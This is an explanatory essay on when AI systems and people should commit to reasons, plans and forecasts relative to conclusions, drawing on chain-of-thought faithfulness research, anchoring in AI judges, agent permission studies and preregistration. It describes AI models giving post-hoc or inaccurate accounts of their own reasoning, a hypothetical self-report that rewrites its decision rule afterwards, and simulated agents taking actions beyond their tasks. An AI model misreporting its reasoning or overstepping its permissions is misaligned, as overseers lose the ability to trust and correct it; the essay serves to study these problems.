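# Should an AI Commit to Its Evidence Before or After Its Conclusion?

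## What a system can be asked to state, and when

People who oversee AI systems often ask for reasons, sources, a plan, a forecast of success or an account of what the system did, as well as an answer. They may ask before the system answers or acts, or afterwards. A *commitment* is a statement recorded beforehand so that a checker can compare it with what follows. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) places human control both before and after an AI agent's work. A person sets rules and escalation conditions before the agent starts, and later reads its logs and justifications. The same statement can give a checker different evidence depending on whether it was made before or after the work.

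In an invented example, a company uses an AI system to screen invoices and allows it to block payments. An invoice for €18,400 arrives from a supplier called Marlow Pumps. The bank account on it differs from the one in the supplier file, and the purchasing records contain no matching order.

The company could set the system up to produce *reasoning-first* output, in which the system writes that the accounts differ and that no order exists, then concludes "fraudulent" and blocks the payment. In *answer-first* output, the system writes "fraudulent", blocks the payment and then gives the same two facts as its grounds.

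The company could also ask for a plan before the system opens any records. The system might write that it will compare the account numbers, search for an order and ask the warehouse whether the pumps arrived. It might add that it will block the payment only if at least two of these checks fail. The company could also ask for a forecast, such as an 85% chance that the auditors will confirm the verdict. The system can give the forecast before the investigation or after the verdict, as long as it does so before the audit. Once the work is over, the company can request a *self-report*, the system's own account of what it did.

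Reasoning-first and answer-first output can differ in nothing but order, which makes them easy to compare. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) describes two prompt templates for models that answer questions about images. The templates share their instructions and swap only the places of explanation and answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the two orders as formulas. Let x be the input (here the invoice and the records), z the explanation and y the answer:

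Reasoning-first: z ~ p(z | x), then y ~ p(y | x, z)

Answer-first: y ~ p(y | x), then z ~ p(z | x, y)

The sign ~ means "drawn from" and the bar means "given". In the answer-first line, y does not depend on z.

### Text written one token at a time

The formulas follow from how most language models produce text. A model uses the prompt and the text written so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process (Bryn Mawr College lecture slides, 2025).

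When the model writes "fraudulent" at the top of an answer-first reply, it has not yet written the sentence about the bank account, so that sentence cannot have affected the verdict. Each token depends on all the tokens before it "but cannot influence them" (*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, 2026). In a reasoning-first reply, the sentence about the bank account is already in the context when the model picks its verdict, so it can make "fraudulent" more likely. It may have no effect, however, because the invoice is also in the context and the model may base its verdict directly on that.

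This argument covers written text only. Models of this kind can plan an ending before they write the beginning, although course notes from Calvin University say they cannot. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet. The researchers found the word "rabbit" active inside the model before it began the line that ended in "rabbit". When they suppressed that concept, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". A model can likewise settle on a verdict before it writes the first sentence of evidence. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found such a *settled answer* on several simple tasks. Planning could also matter in answer-first output, since a model might choose a verdict because it will be easy to justify. The expected justification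 would then have shaped the verdict, though the written sentences would not have.

Diffusion language models are an exception to the rule. They start with every position blank and fill the positions in whatever order they are most confident about. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) tracked when each position became final and found that an answer at the bottom of a reply can become final before the reasons above it. A checker therefore needs the record of the decoding steps for these models, because the order of the text doesn't show which part was settled first.

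### Three histories behind the same reply

Suppose the finished reply gives the changed account and the missing order as reasons, and "fraudulent" as the verdict. The system could have arrived at this reply in at least three ways.

- Invoice → reasons → verdict. The model writes down the mismatch, and the written mismatch makes the verdict likely.
- Invoice → verdict → reasons. The written verdict becomes part of the context, and the model composes grounds that suit it.
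- Invoice → hidden judgement → reasons and verdict. Something inside the model, perhaps a reaction to an unfamiliar supplier name, produces both pieces of text, and neither causes the other.

Whether a system writes its verdict or its reasons first, the part written second cannot have led to the part written first. A hidden judgement is possible with either order.

In an answer-first reply, an experimenter can help determine whether the model's reasons depend on its written verdict or on an earlier judgement by changing the verdict. For example, they could replace "fraudulent" with "legitimate" in a reply about an invoice and let the model continue. If it then argues that the invoice is legitimate, the written verdict was shaping the reasons. If it still argues for fraud, an earlier judgement is the better explanation.

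In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) altered the *chain of thought*, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer, by replacing it with random reasoning. Separately, they added a false hint to the instruction, of the form "I think the answer is w". They then tested whether each change lowered accuracy by more than chance. On three-digit multiplication, the random chain lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 81.6% to 4.0%, and the false hint did no harm. They call this pattern, in which the answer depends on the written steps, a *causal chain*. On nine-digit addition, the random chain lowered GPT-4's accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, while the hint lowered it by 17. They call this *common cause* and interpret the chain as an explanation of a belief the model already held. They also describe *full connection*, in which both the hint and the chain matter,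 and *isolation*, in which neither does, which suggests a memorised answer.

The causal chain fitted 30% of the pairings of model and task for ordinary language models and 63% for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before replying. Each group had thirty pairings, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. The labels are crude because each depends on whether an effect passed a significance test, and the researchers expect real models to mix reasoning with explaining. The experiment showed that a hint changed the answer and the chain of reasoning did not, but it did not observe a hidden belief.

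Reading the responses alone would not have revealed this. According to *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024), an earlier study of the same patterns, it is hard to tell from a response that its chain of thought and answer are disconnected unless they contradict each other.

### Accuracy without causation

An explanation written after the conclusion can still be true. If the hidden judgement about Marlow Pumps did rest on the changed bank account, then a later sentence naming the bank account is correct, because the same internal process produced both the conclusion and the explanation. An explanation is a *post-hoc rationalization* when the model reached its conclusion in some other way than the stated reasons suggest.

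The match between stated reasons and what produced the answer is usually called *faithfulness*. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) distinguishes two kinds. Explanatory faithfulness requires only that the explanation reflect how the model decided, so an explanation written after the answer can have it. Causal faithfulness also requires that the answer depend on the written reasoning, so the reasoning has to come first.

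*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) provides the best example of accurate reports that did not cause the choices they describe. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 fictional characters, each of whom weighed five attributes (of a condo, say) according to random numbers that never appeared in the training data. They estimated the models' actual weights from new choices and asked the models in separate sessions to report their weights. Reported and actual weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the training on choices, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos does not explain the result. After practice at reporting, the correlations rose to about 0.75. A correlation of 0.5 leaves most of the variation in the weights unexplained, so a company would not want to rely on such a report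 to defend blocking a payment.

Researchers disagree about whether models have any special view of their own workings. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models trained to explain themselves did so more accurately than other models trained to explain them, though the skill often had to be taught. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cites a finding that models predict their own sampling temperature (a setting for how random their output is) no better than they predict that of other models. A model can also give a correct answer with a plausible but wrong explanation of how it got there. Anthropic traced how Claude adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel routes, one estimating the sum and the other determining its last digit. When asked how it had got 95, Claude instead described carrying the 1, as taught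 in school.

### Private reasoning

Most current models produce a chain of thought before the visible reply, and the reader does not see it in full, so a checker no longer has the whole text to work from. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can get either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, which is the default on recent models. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy, with optional summaries in place of the raw text, and Google's *Gemini thinking* also describes summaries of the model's thoughts.

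Because of this *private reasoning*, the order of the visible text doesn't reliably show whether the model weighed the evidence before reaching its conclusion. In an answer-first reply, the model may have spent pages comparing account numbers in private before writing "fraudulent" as its first visible word. The explanation below the verdict still did not cause it, but the private text may have, and the explanation may be a fair summary of that text. In a reasoning-first reply, the model may have settled on fraud in private and then laid out evidence that leads up to it. OpenAI notes that its models can also alternate between the two kinds of text, writing visible text before and between stretches of private thinking.

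An overseer who wants a genuine answer-first reply therefore has to switch off private reasoning, and some models do not allow this. Anthropic lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 among those that reject the request. These models may still skip private reasoning on simple questions, and a developer can tell when they do because the response has no reasoning block. Asking a model to copy its private reasoning into the reply is not a reliable workaround, because several Claude models may refuse.

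### Five things a checker may want to verify

"Is this a good explanation?" is too vague a question for the company's auditor. It covers at least five checks, and a reply can pass some and fail others.

The auditor may want to know whether the stated facts are true. The supplier file settles that, whichever order the system wrote in. A separate matter is whether the conclusion follows from those facts. Cox and colleagues cross these two checks in a small grid:

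| | The conclusion follows | The conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| All stated facts are true | Sound reasoning | Non-entailment |
| At least one is false | Confabulation | Hallucination |

They filled the grid by altering models' internal activations to push the models towards wrong answers. One model supported its new answer by asserting that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, a false premise from which the conclusion followed. In other cases, the premises were true but did not support the model's conclusion.

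A reply about Marlow Pumps could fall in the "sound reasoning" cell even though the verdict came from the supplier's name. Whether the stated reasons *caused* the conclusion is a third question, and a persuasive text doesn't help answer it. Sun separates faithfulness from *plausibility*, which is how coherent and convincing an explanation seems to people. Confusing the two can cause harm. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who accepts a model's unfaithful explanation without checking it and treats the patient wrongly.

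Nobody can look up the true cause. As Sun points out, a model's reasoning has no observable ground truth, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy. One such proxy is to take the reasons away. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, call reasoning post-hoc when the model did not need it at all to reach its answer. They compare p, the probability of the answer after the chain of thought, with q, its probability when they instruct the model not to reason:

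Necessity = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)

If the model gives "fraudulent" a probability of 0.9 with or without its reasons, the score is 0. If the probability drops to 0.1 without them, the score is about 0.91. A low score doesn't show that the model ignored its reasons, because it may have used them even if it didn't need them. On one task, Cox and colleagues found that models mostly kept their answers when the chain of reasoning was removed but often changed them when given a misleading chain.

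The fourth check is whether anyone changed the statement after the result was known. Suppose the missing order turns up and the warehouse confirms delivery, so that only the bank account check fails, but the system blocks the payment anyway. Its self-report might then describe the rule as "block whenever the account has changed". A reader could detect the change only by comparing the report with the earlier plan, which required two failed checks. Scientists guard against the same kind of change by filing dated research plans before they see their data. Putting the plan first within a single reply doesn't provide this protection, so the company needs a dated copy that the system cannot edit.

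Finally, the auditor may ask whether the statement predicts what the system will do next. If the changed account and the missing order are the real grounds, the system should pay an otherwise identical invoice that has the right account and a valid order, and the auditor can submit one to check. Sun describes a related test, in which researchers insert a word into the input and, if the model's answer flips, look for that word in the explanation. Here the auditor would change only the supplier's name and, if the verdict flipped, look for the name in the stated grounds. Checking a forecast takes many cases, because a single invoice that turns out to be legitimate does not show that a forecast of 85% was wrong. The forecasts are *calibrated* if audits confirm about 85 in 100 of all the verdicts to which the system attached 85%.

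## How order affects people who decide and people who check

People can also reach a verdict first and find reasons for it afterwards. An employee who approves a payment to Marlow Pumps may do this, and so may an auditor who sees the verdict at the top of the file. Psychologists, judges and forensic scientists worked on this problem for decades before anyone asked a language model to explain its answers. Several of their remedies just change when people see the evidence and when they commit to a conclusion.

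### Reasons people give for their own choices

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published a set of small experiments on whether people know what influenced them. In the best known, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned its position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers suggested that position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

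In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Some pairs were meant to prime a later answer. For example, "ocean" and "moon" might make a student think of "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, priming raised the share of expected answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, yet they explained their answers with other sensible reasons, such as that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people arrive at such explanations by working out what would plausibly cause a choice, much as an onlooker might.

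They had deliberately picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they conceded that the shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study is a poor test of introspection, because the cause of a decision process is not part of the process itself. But an auditor wants to know the cause. A better reason for optimism is that Morris, Carlson, Kober and Crockett (2023) found that people choosing between options with several attributes could report fairly accurately how much weight they gave each one. GPT-4o could also do this to some degree when choosing between condos.

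Nisbett and Wilson could show only that a group's reasons were wrong on average. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues caught individuals giving reasons for choices they had not made. They showed pairs of photographs of women's faces to 120 people and asked which face was more attractive. On some rounds they handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three of the fifteen rounds, they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

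Participants noticed the switch at the time in only 13% of the 354 switched rounds. Including everyone who later claimed to have suspected something, the figure was at most 26%. Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of switched choices and explanations of real ones. About 13% of the explanations for switched faces cited something that only the wrong face had, such as earrings. Another 11% cited a feature of the face the person had really chosen, such as a smile, even though the person was holding a photograph of someone solemn. So some people still gave their original reasons, but someone reading only the explanations could not have told which ones they were.

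This effect, called *choice blindness*, has held up well. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) switched the jams and teas that shoppers had chosen, and the shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches. That study came from the same Swedish laboratory, but McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), working elsewhere, switched people's pension choices and found a similar detection rate of 37%. The switch can also affect later choices. When Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) had people choose between the same faces again, they were more likely to pick the ones they had originally rejected.

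Memory for earlier opinions is no more reliable. In 1973 George Goethals and Richard Reckman reported an experiment on high-school students' views of busing, the policy of transporting children to other schools for racial integration. A week or two after the students filled in a questionnaire, a persuasive student working for the experimenters argued them out of their position. The experimenters then asked the students what they had originally thought, warning that the answers would be checked against the questionnaire. On average, students who had supported busing recalled having opposed it. None said that the discussion had changed their mind. The students had no obvious reason to lie and knew that a record existed, so their mistake is a good reason to keep a dated copy of a plan even when everyone involved is honest.

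### Expecting to answer for a decision

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied what people do when they know they will have to justify themselves. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some participants believed their answers were anonymous. Others expected to defend their answers to another participant, whose views were liberal, conservative or unknown. Half wrote down their thoughts before marking their position on a scale, and half marked their position first.

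The researchers scored the written thoughts for *integrative complexity*, which measures whether a writer sees more than one side of an issue and connects the sides. A writer who only called capital punishment barbaric scored 1, while one torn between disgust at terrible crimes and fear of executing an innocent person scored 3.

People who had not yet taken a position shifted towards the audience's opinions if they knew them. If they did not know them, they thought in more complex ways and tried to anticipate objections, which Tetlock calls *preemptive self-criticism*. People who had already taken a position put most of their effort into defending it. In a 2017 interview with Government Executive, Tetlock said that this kind of defence makes people "more extreme and more rigid".

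That experiment tested when people committed themselves, but everyone who had to justify a view knew it from the start. In *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (1987), Tetlock and Kim varied when people learned that they were accountable. Participants read a stranger's answers to 16 items of a personality test and predicted the answers to 16 more. Some learned before reading that they would have to justify their predictions, and others learned only after reading. The early warning made the predictions more accurate and the participants' confidence more appropriate, but the late warning did not.

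*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability encourages self-critical thinking. Before they form an opinion, people need to learn that they will have to justify it, and they should not know what the audience thinks. It also helps if they expect the audience to be well informed and to care about accuracy and about how they reached their view. Other research groups have found parts of the same pattern. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers) cites studies in which accountability improved the calibration of probability estimates, and others in which it made people stick with failing investments. Accountable people also sometimes gave more weight to uninformative details, perhaps because conscientious people hesitate to leave anything out.

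The company with the suspicious invoice could easily apply this. Before the review, it would tell the employee that an auditor will ask how they reached their decision, without hinting at which decision the auditor expects.

### Criteria chosen before the candidates appear

People who want a particular result can change the standard without distorting the facts. Uhlmann and Cohen showed this in three hiring experiments in *Constructed Criteria* (2005). In one, participants assessed a man or a woman for police chief. The applicant had either a good education or experience on the streets. Participants decided that the job called for whichever strength the man had, though they did not rate him as better educated or more experienced than the woman.

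Each assessment looked reasonable by itself, because a police chief can plausibly need either quality. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared groups of participants who had seen different applicants. The discrimination disappeared when participants had to commit to their criteria before learning the applicant's gender.

More than one laboratory has found that people shift their criteria. *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six studies in which people appeared unbiased by using respectable criteria to justify choices that gender or race had influenced. Uhlmann and Cohen's evidence that early commitment helps is thinner, because it comes from a single experiment with invented applicants. Early commitment stops an employer from tailoring the standard to a favoured candidate, but the employer can still commit in advance to a standard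 that suits a favoured group.

### Reasons that a court will accept

American courts judge a government agency's action by the reasons the agency gave when it acted. Under the *Chenery rule*, named after two Supreme Court decisions from the 1940s, neither the agency's lawyers nor the judges can substitute better reasons later.

The original dispute concerned managers who had bought shares in their utility company while it was reorganising. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, refused to let them convert those shares on the same terms as other shareholders. It based the refusal on earlier court rulings about the duties of people who manage other people's property. In 1943 the Supreme Court held that those rulings did not support the refusal. The Commission's lawyers argued that its experience with such reorganisations justified the refusal anyway,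 but the Commission had not relied on that experience when it made the decision, so the Court sent the case back. The Commission reached the same result, this time basing it on its experience and the statute, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

The rule exists because Congress gave the decision to the agency. If lawyers could supply the reasons later, nobody with the authority to decide would have weighed them. The rule also gives people affected by a decision fixed reasons to contest, and it encourages officials to think before they act. But in the same dispute, it led to four more years of proceedings that left the managers no better off.

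The Supreme Court applied the rule strictly in 2020, when it reviewed the decision to end DACA, a programme that shields from deportation people who came to the United States as children. A new secretary of homeland security offered further reasons nine months after the decision. The Court refused to consider most of them and said the department could defend its original reasons or make a new decision. Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected in dissent that the new reasons came from the head of the agency, not from lawyers during a lawsuit.

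A reason given at the time of a decision passes the Chenery test of timing, but it may not have produced the decision. In 2019 the Supreme Court considered a plan to ask about citizenship in the national census. The commerce secretary had said at the time that the question would help enforce voting rights. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question long before anyone raised voting rights, and the Court found his stated reason contrived.

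### Checkers who see the conclusion first

A checker who reads a verdict before the evidence may give it too much weight. Psychologists call this *anchoring*. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) describes the classic demonstration by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People guessed 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. The usual explanation is that people start from the number in front of them and adjust too little. The effect also appears in courtroom sentencing and property valuation, and expertise does not remove it.

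People cannot reliably say how much an anchor influenced them. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson described, 60 students made estimates after seeing an anchor and then rated how much they had relied on it. They reported moderate reliance whether the anchor had influenced them heavily or not at all. An auditor's assurance that she ignored the system's verdict is therefore weak evidence that she did.

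An AI's verdict is more informative than a number from a wheel of fortune, so a sensible auditor should lean towards it if the system is usually right. But her agreement then adds less evidence that the verdict is correct, because she didn't form her opinion independently. Seeing a finished piece of work can influence reviewers in a similar way. For example, AI reviewers can become too confident about a software patch when they can see it.

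In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the examiners had partly reasoned backwards, reading features of Mayfield's clear print into the blurred one from Madrid. Forensic scientists have developed a procedure to guard against this kind of error, called *linear sequential unmasking*. An examiner studies the trace from the crime scene and records its features before seeing the suspect's sample. The examiner may revise the notes afterwards, but the first version stays on file.

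Ulery and colleagues (2015) had 170 fingerprint examiners mark a print's features before and during its comparison with a second print. In 90% of declared matches, the examiner had added or deleted features after seeing the second print. Much of this was probably harmless, since a clear print can show an examiner where to look in a smudged one. But in the study's one false match, the examiner had added almost all of the matching features during the comparison. A supervisor with both versions on file could have spotted this without knowing whose print it was.

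AI tools can impose the same order on their users. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. One design made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and a third made them ask for it. Together, these three designs reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions, compared with designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. People most disliked the designs that helped them most, and the benefit went mainly to those who enjoy effortful thinking.

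Deciding before seeing an AI system's opinion does not always make people more accurate. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 clinicians worked through diagnostic cases. Those who saw the AI system's opinion first averaged 85%, and those who gave their own opinion first averaged 82%, a difference small enough to be chance. Clinicians with conventional resources averaged 75%, and the AI system alone scored 90%. When the system is better than the person, having the person decide first does little for accuracy, but it matters more when the person's job is to catch the system's mistakes.

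In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Tim Miller (2023) proposes leaving out the recommendation. The user suggests explanations, and the tool gives evidence for and against each one. An auditor could ask what evidence supports fraud by Marlow Pumps and what evidence supports an ordinary change of bank. When Le and colleagues (2024) tested a tool of this kind, people made more accurate decisions with it than with recommendations and relied on it less, although they ignored good evidence slightly more often. If the tool had already reached a conclusion of fraud, its choice of evidence could still be slanted, and the auditor would not see a verdict that might alert her to this.

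### AI judges shown an earlier score

Companies now often use one model to check another's work, and the checking model may also see an earlier score. Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models grade 20 fixed texts on a scale from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In the basic version, a model saw the task, the text and the marking guide. In another version, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score. The researchers picked that score at random from below the pass mark, so it was unrelated to the text's quality.

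Seven of the eight models gave lower marks on average when they saw the earlier score. The drop ranged from 0.03 points for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. Marks for code reviews changed least. Nothing indicated to the models that the score was random, and a real low score would have been some evidence of a weak text. Even so, a company that treated the second mark as independent would count part of the first mark twice.

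The size of the earlier score sometimes made no difference. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave a 5 with 93% probability when it saw no earlier score. With an earlier score in the prompt, it gave a 4 almost every time, whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. The model seems to have reacted more to being told that the text had failed before than to the particular number. The attempt number, which the researchers added at the same time, might also have contributed.

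They also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 human-labelled items from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. An older model had got 222 of these wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of those errors without seeing the wrong labels, but only 11% when it saw them. Wrong labels also made it change correct answers. When the researchers supplied wrong labels for 167 items that GPT-4.1 labelled correctly on its own, it switched to the wrong label on 17.

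Making the judge reason first did not solve the problem. On a summarising task, the earlier score lowered GPT-4.1's marks by 0.43 points, and by 0.63 when the model had to analyse each criterion before scoring. The earlier score was already in the context when the model wrote its analysis, so the score could bias the analysis too. A warning to disregard the score did not help on that task, although it did prevent the average loss of accuracy on the campaign labels. The surest remedy is to remove the score from the file. All eight models are older than today's leading ones, which may react more or less strongly.

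### Permission rules written in advance

An overseer can also commit in advance by deciding what an AI agent may do before it asks. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compares this with deciding case by case. In a preregistered study, 113 people who did not work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks the user had set. The other seven, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

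One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the person, including all seven that went too far. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

People who wrote rules blocked the fewest excessive actions, about 40%, compared with 60% for people who decided every case and 54% for people with the reviewing model. Only the difference from case-by-case approval remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but writing them took up much of the time saved.

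The weakness was mostly in the rules people wrote. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which postponed the decision until the agent was about to act. They then approved 67% of the excessive actions referred to them, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action by hand. Yan could not establish why. The comparison is uneven because people with rules saw only the actions they had chosen to be asked about. The day was also simulated, so no real money or data was at risk.

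"Never" rules stopped 31 excessive actions, but they also stopped 11 that the tasks required. That trade-off does not fully explain participants' reluctance to set such rules. Every action involving private information went beyond the tasks, so a "never" rule there would not have blocked any required action. Participants could not have known this in advance, and only 10 of the 35 chose that rule.

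Before the simulated day, participants had also said how they wanted the assistant to handle particular actions. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" about an excessive action but later wrote an "ask" rule that covered it. When the assistant asked, participants approved the action in 24 of those cases.

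## Pre-registration in science

In *pre-registration*, researchers record their hypotheses and analysis plan, with a date, before they see the data. Researchers who choose their analysis after seeing the data have more freedom to justify whatever they conclude, much as an employer who sets the criteria after meeting the candidates can justify almost any appointment.

Psychologists took up pre-registration in the 2010s, after researchers repeated many published studies and failed to get the same results. The problem extends beyond psychology. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* retested 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. At least half of the new tests had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, yet only 55% of the claims replicated.

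### Choosing an analysis after seeing the data

Most such studies rely on a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. A researcher who tests a treatment that does nothing therefore has a 5% chance of a false positive on a single test.

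That figure no longer holds if the researcher tries several analyses and reports the one that works. This is *p-hacking*, and it doesn't require dishonesty. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) looked at about 30 articles to see how psychologists dealt with suspiciously fast reaction times. Some dropped the fastest 2.5%, while others dropped everything under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. Each rule is defensible, so a researcher who hopes for a certain result can pick the rule that produces it and feel justified.

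"False-Positive Psychology" shows how selective reporting can produce evidence for an impossible claim, in this case that a song makes people younger. Twenty students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, then gave their birth dates. After an adjustment for the age of each student's father, the Beatles group was almost a year and a half younger, with a p-value of 0.04. The students and the statistics were real, but the first account of the experiment left out a third song, many other questions, and the researchers' checks of the results after about every ten participants. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, the difference was far from significant.

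They also simulated several common practices 15,000 times each, using data with no real effect, and counted how often at least one analysis was statistically significant.

| What the researcher is free to do | False positives |
|---|---|
| Test two related outcomes and their average | 9.5% |
| Add ten people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or let the effect differ by gender | 11.7% |
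| Run three conditions and drop one if that helps | 12.6% |
| All of these | 60.7% |

Checking results frequently during data collection produces more false positives than one might expect. A researcher who tests at 10 people per group, and again after adding each further person per group until there are 50, gets a false positive 22% of the time. In a survey that Simmons and colleagues cite, about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted they had looked at their results before deciding whether to collect more data.

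A researcher can also keep the analysis and change the hypothesis. Kerr (1998) coined the title word of *HARKing*, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", and defined it as presenting a hypothesis that came from the results as if it had come before them. FORRT's glossary entry *HARKing* gives the example of a researcher who finds an effect in one subgroup and then writes an introduction that predicts it. Readers will mistake the pattern that prompted the hypothesis for a successful test of it.

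Some HARKing is probably sincere. A researcher may come to believe that she expected the result all along, like the students who misremembered their old views on busing. Kerr suspected that HARKing does more harm than good, but he conceded that the question was open. In *The Costs of HARKing*, Rubin (2022) reviewed the twelve harms Kerr proposed and judged them misconceived or unproven.

### What one significant result is worth

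Suppose a treatment does nothing and a researcher tests it on 20 unrelated outcomes. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly showing no effect, so the chance that all 20 are correct is 0.95^20, or 36%. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore 64%.

When a study reports a significant result, readers usually want to know how likely the effect is to be real. That depends on the *prior*, the share of tested hypotheses that are true, and on the *power* of the test, its chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 hypotheses are true and each test has 80% power. One researcher registers a single test of each hypothesis, while another runs 20 independent tests of each and reports any that succeed.

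| | One registered test | Best of 20 tests |
|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses with a significant result | 80 of 100 | almost 100 of 100 |
| False hypotheses with a significant result | 45 of 900 | about 577 of 900 |
| Share of significant results that are real | 80 ÷ 125 = 64% | 100 ÷ 677 = 15% |

(This 64% matches the earlier one only by coincidence.)

The right-hand column assumes that a real effect would change all 20 outcomes, so that at least one test would almost certainly detect it. It also assumes that the tests are independent, but analyses of the same participants usually overlap, which makes a false positive less likely. Three independent tests would give at least one false positive 14% of the time, compared with the 9.5% that Simmons and colleagues got for two related outcomes and their average. The same arithmetic applies to an AI system, which can run far more tests.

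A reader who saw all 20 results could easily tell a real effect, which would produce about 16 significant results, from a useless treatment, which would produce about one. The harm comes from hiding the other 19 tests, so Simmons and colleagues proposed disclosure. They wanted researchers to set a rule for when to stop collecting data, list every variable and condition, and report results both with and without any exclusions or adjustments. They admitted that these rules would not stop someone determined to deceive. Readers have to trust that the disclosed list is complete unless they have a registration to check it against.

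### Comparing the plan with the paper

Nobody can edit a registration once it is filed. Pick, Takola and colleagues write in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology* that researchers can publish it at once or keep it private for a while, for instance on the Open Science Framework, a free website for research records. In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, the philosopher Maziarz (2026) quotes a demanding standard from Wicherts and colleagues (2016), under which the plan should cover every step from the hypothesis to the final report, allow only one reading of each step, and rule out any other steps.

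In an invented example, a psychologist tests whether auditors miss less fraud when they read the evidence before an AI system's verdict. A reader compares her registration with her paper.

| | Registered in March | Published in November |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 120 auditors | 146 auditors |
| Main outcome | Share of fraudulent invoices missed | Share of all invoices judged wrongly |
| Exclusions | Anyone who finishes in under 10 minutes | Anyone who finishes in under 15 minutes |
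| Test | Difference between group averages | The same, adjusted for experience |

Any of these changes could be innocent. Perhaps 26 more auditors signed up than she expected. But she might also have found nothing with 120 and kept recruiting. The reader would check whether the paper reports and explains each change, and whether it includes the result of the original analysis. The reader should also check that she registered the plan before she collected the data. If the data already existed, the registration date proves less, because she could have looked at them first.

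Ordinary registration does not guarantee that a study will be published. If the psychologist finds no effect, a journal may reject her paper, or she may never write it. With a *Registered Report*, the journal decides before she collects data. She submits her introduction and methods, and expert reviewers can ask her to fix the design. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the study whatever the results, as long as she follows the plan. Reviewers then check the finished paper to confirm that she did.

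### Why the date should matter at all

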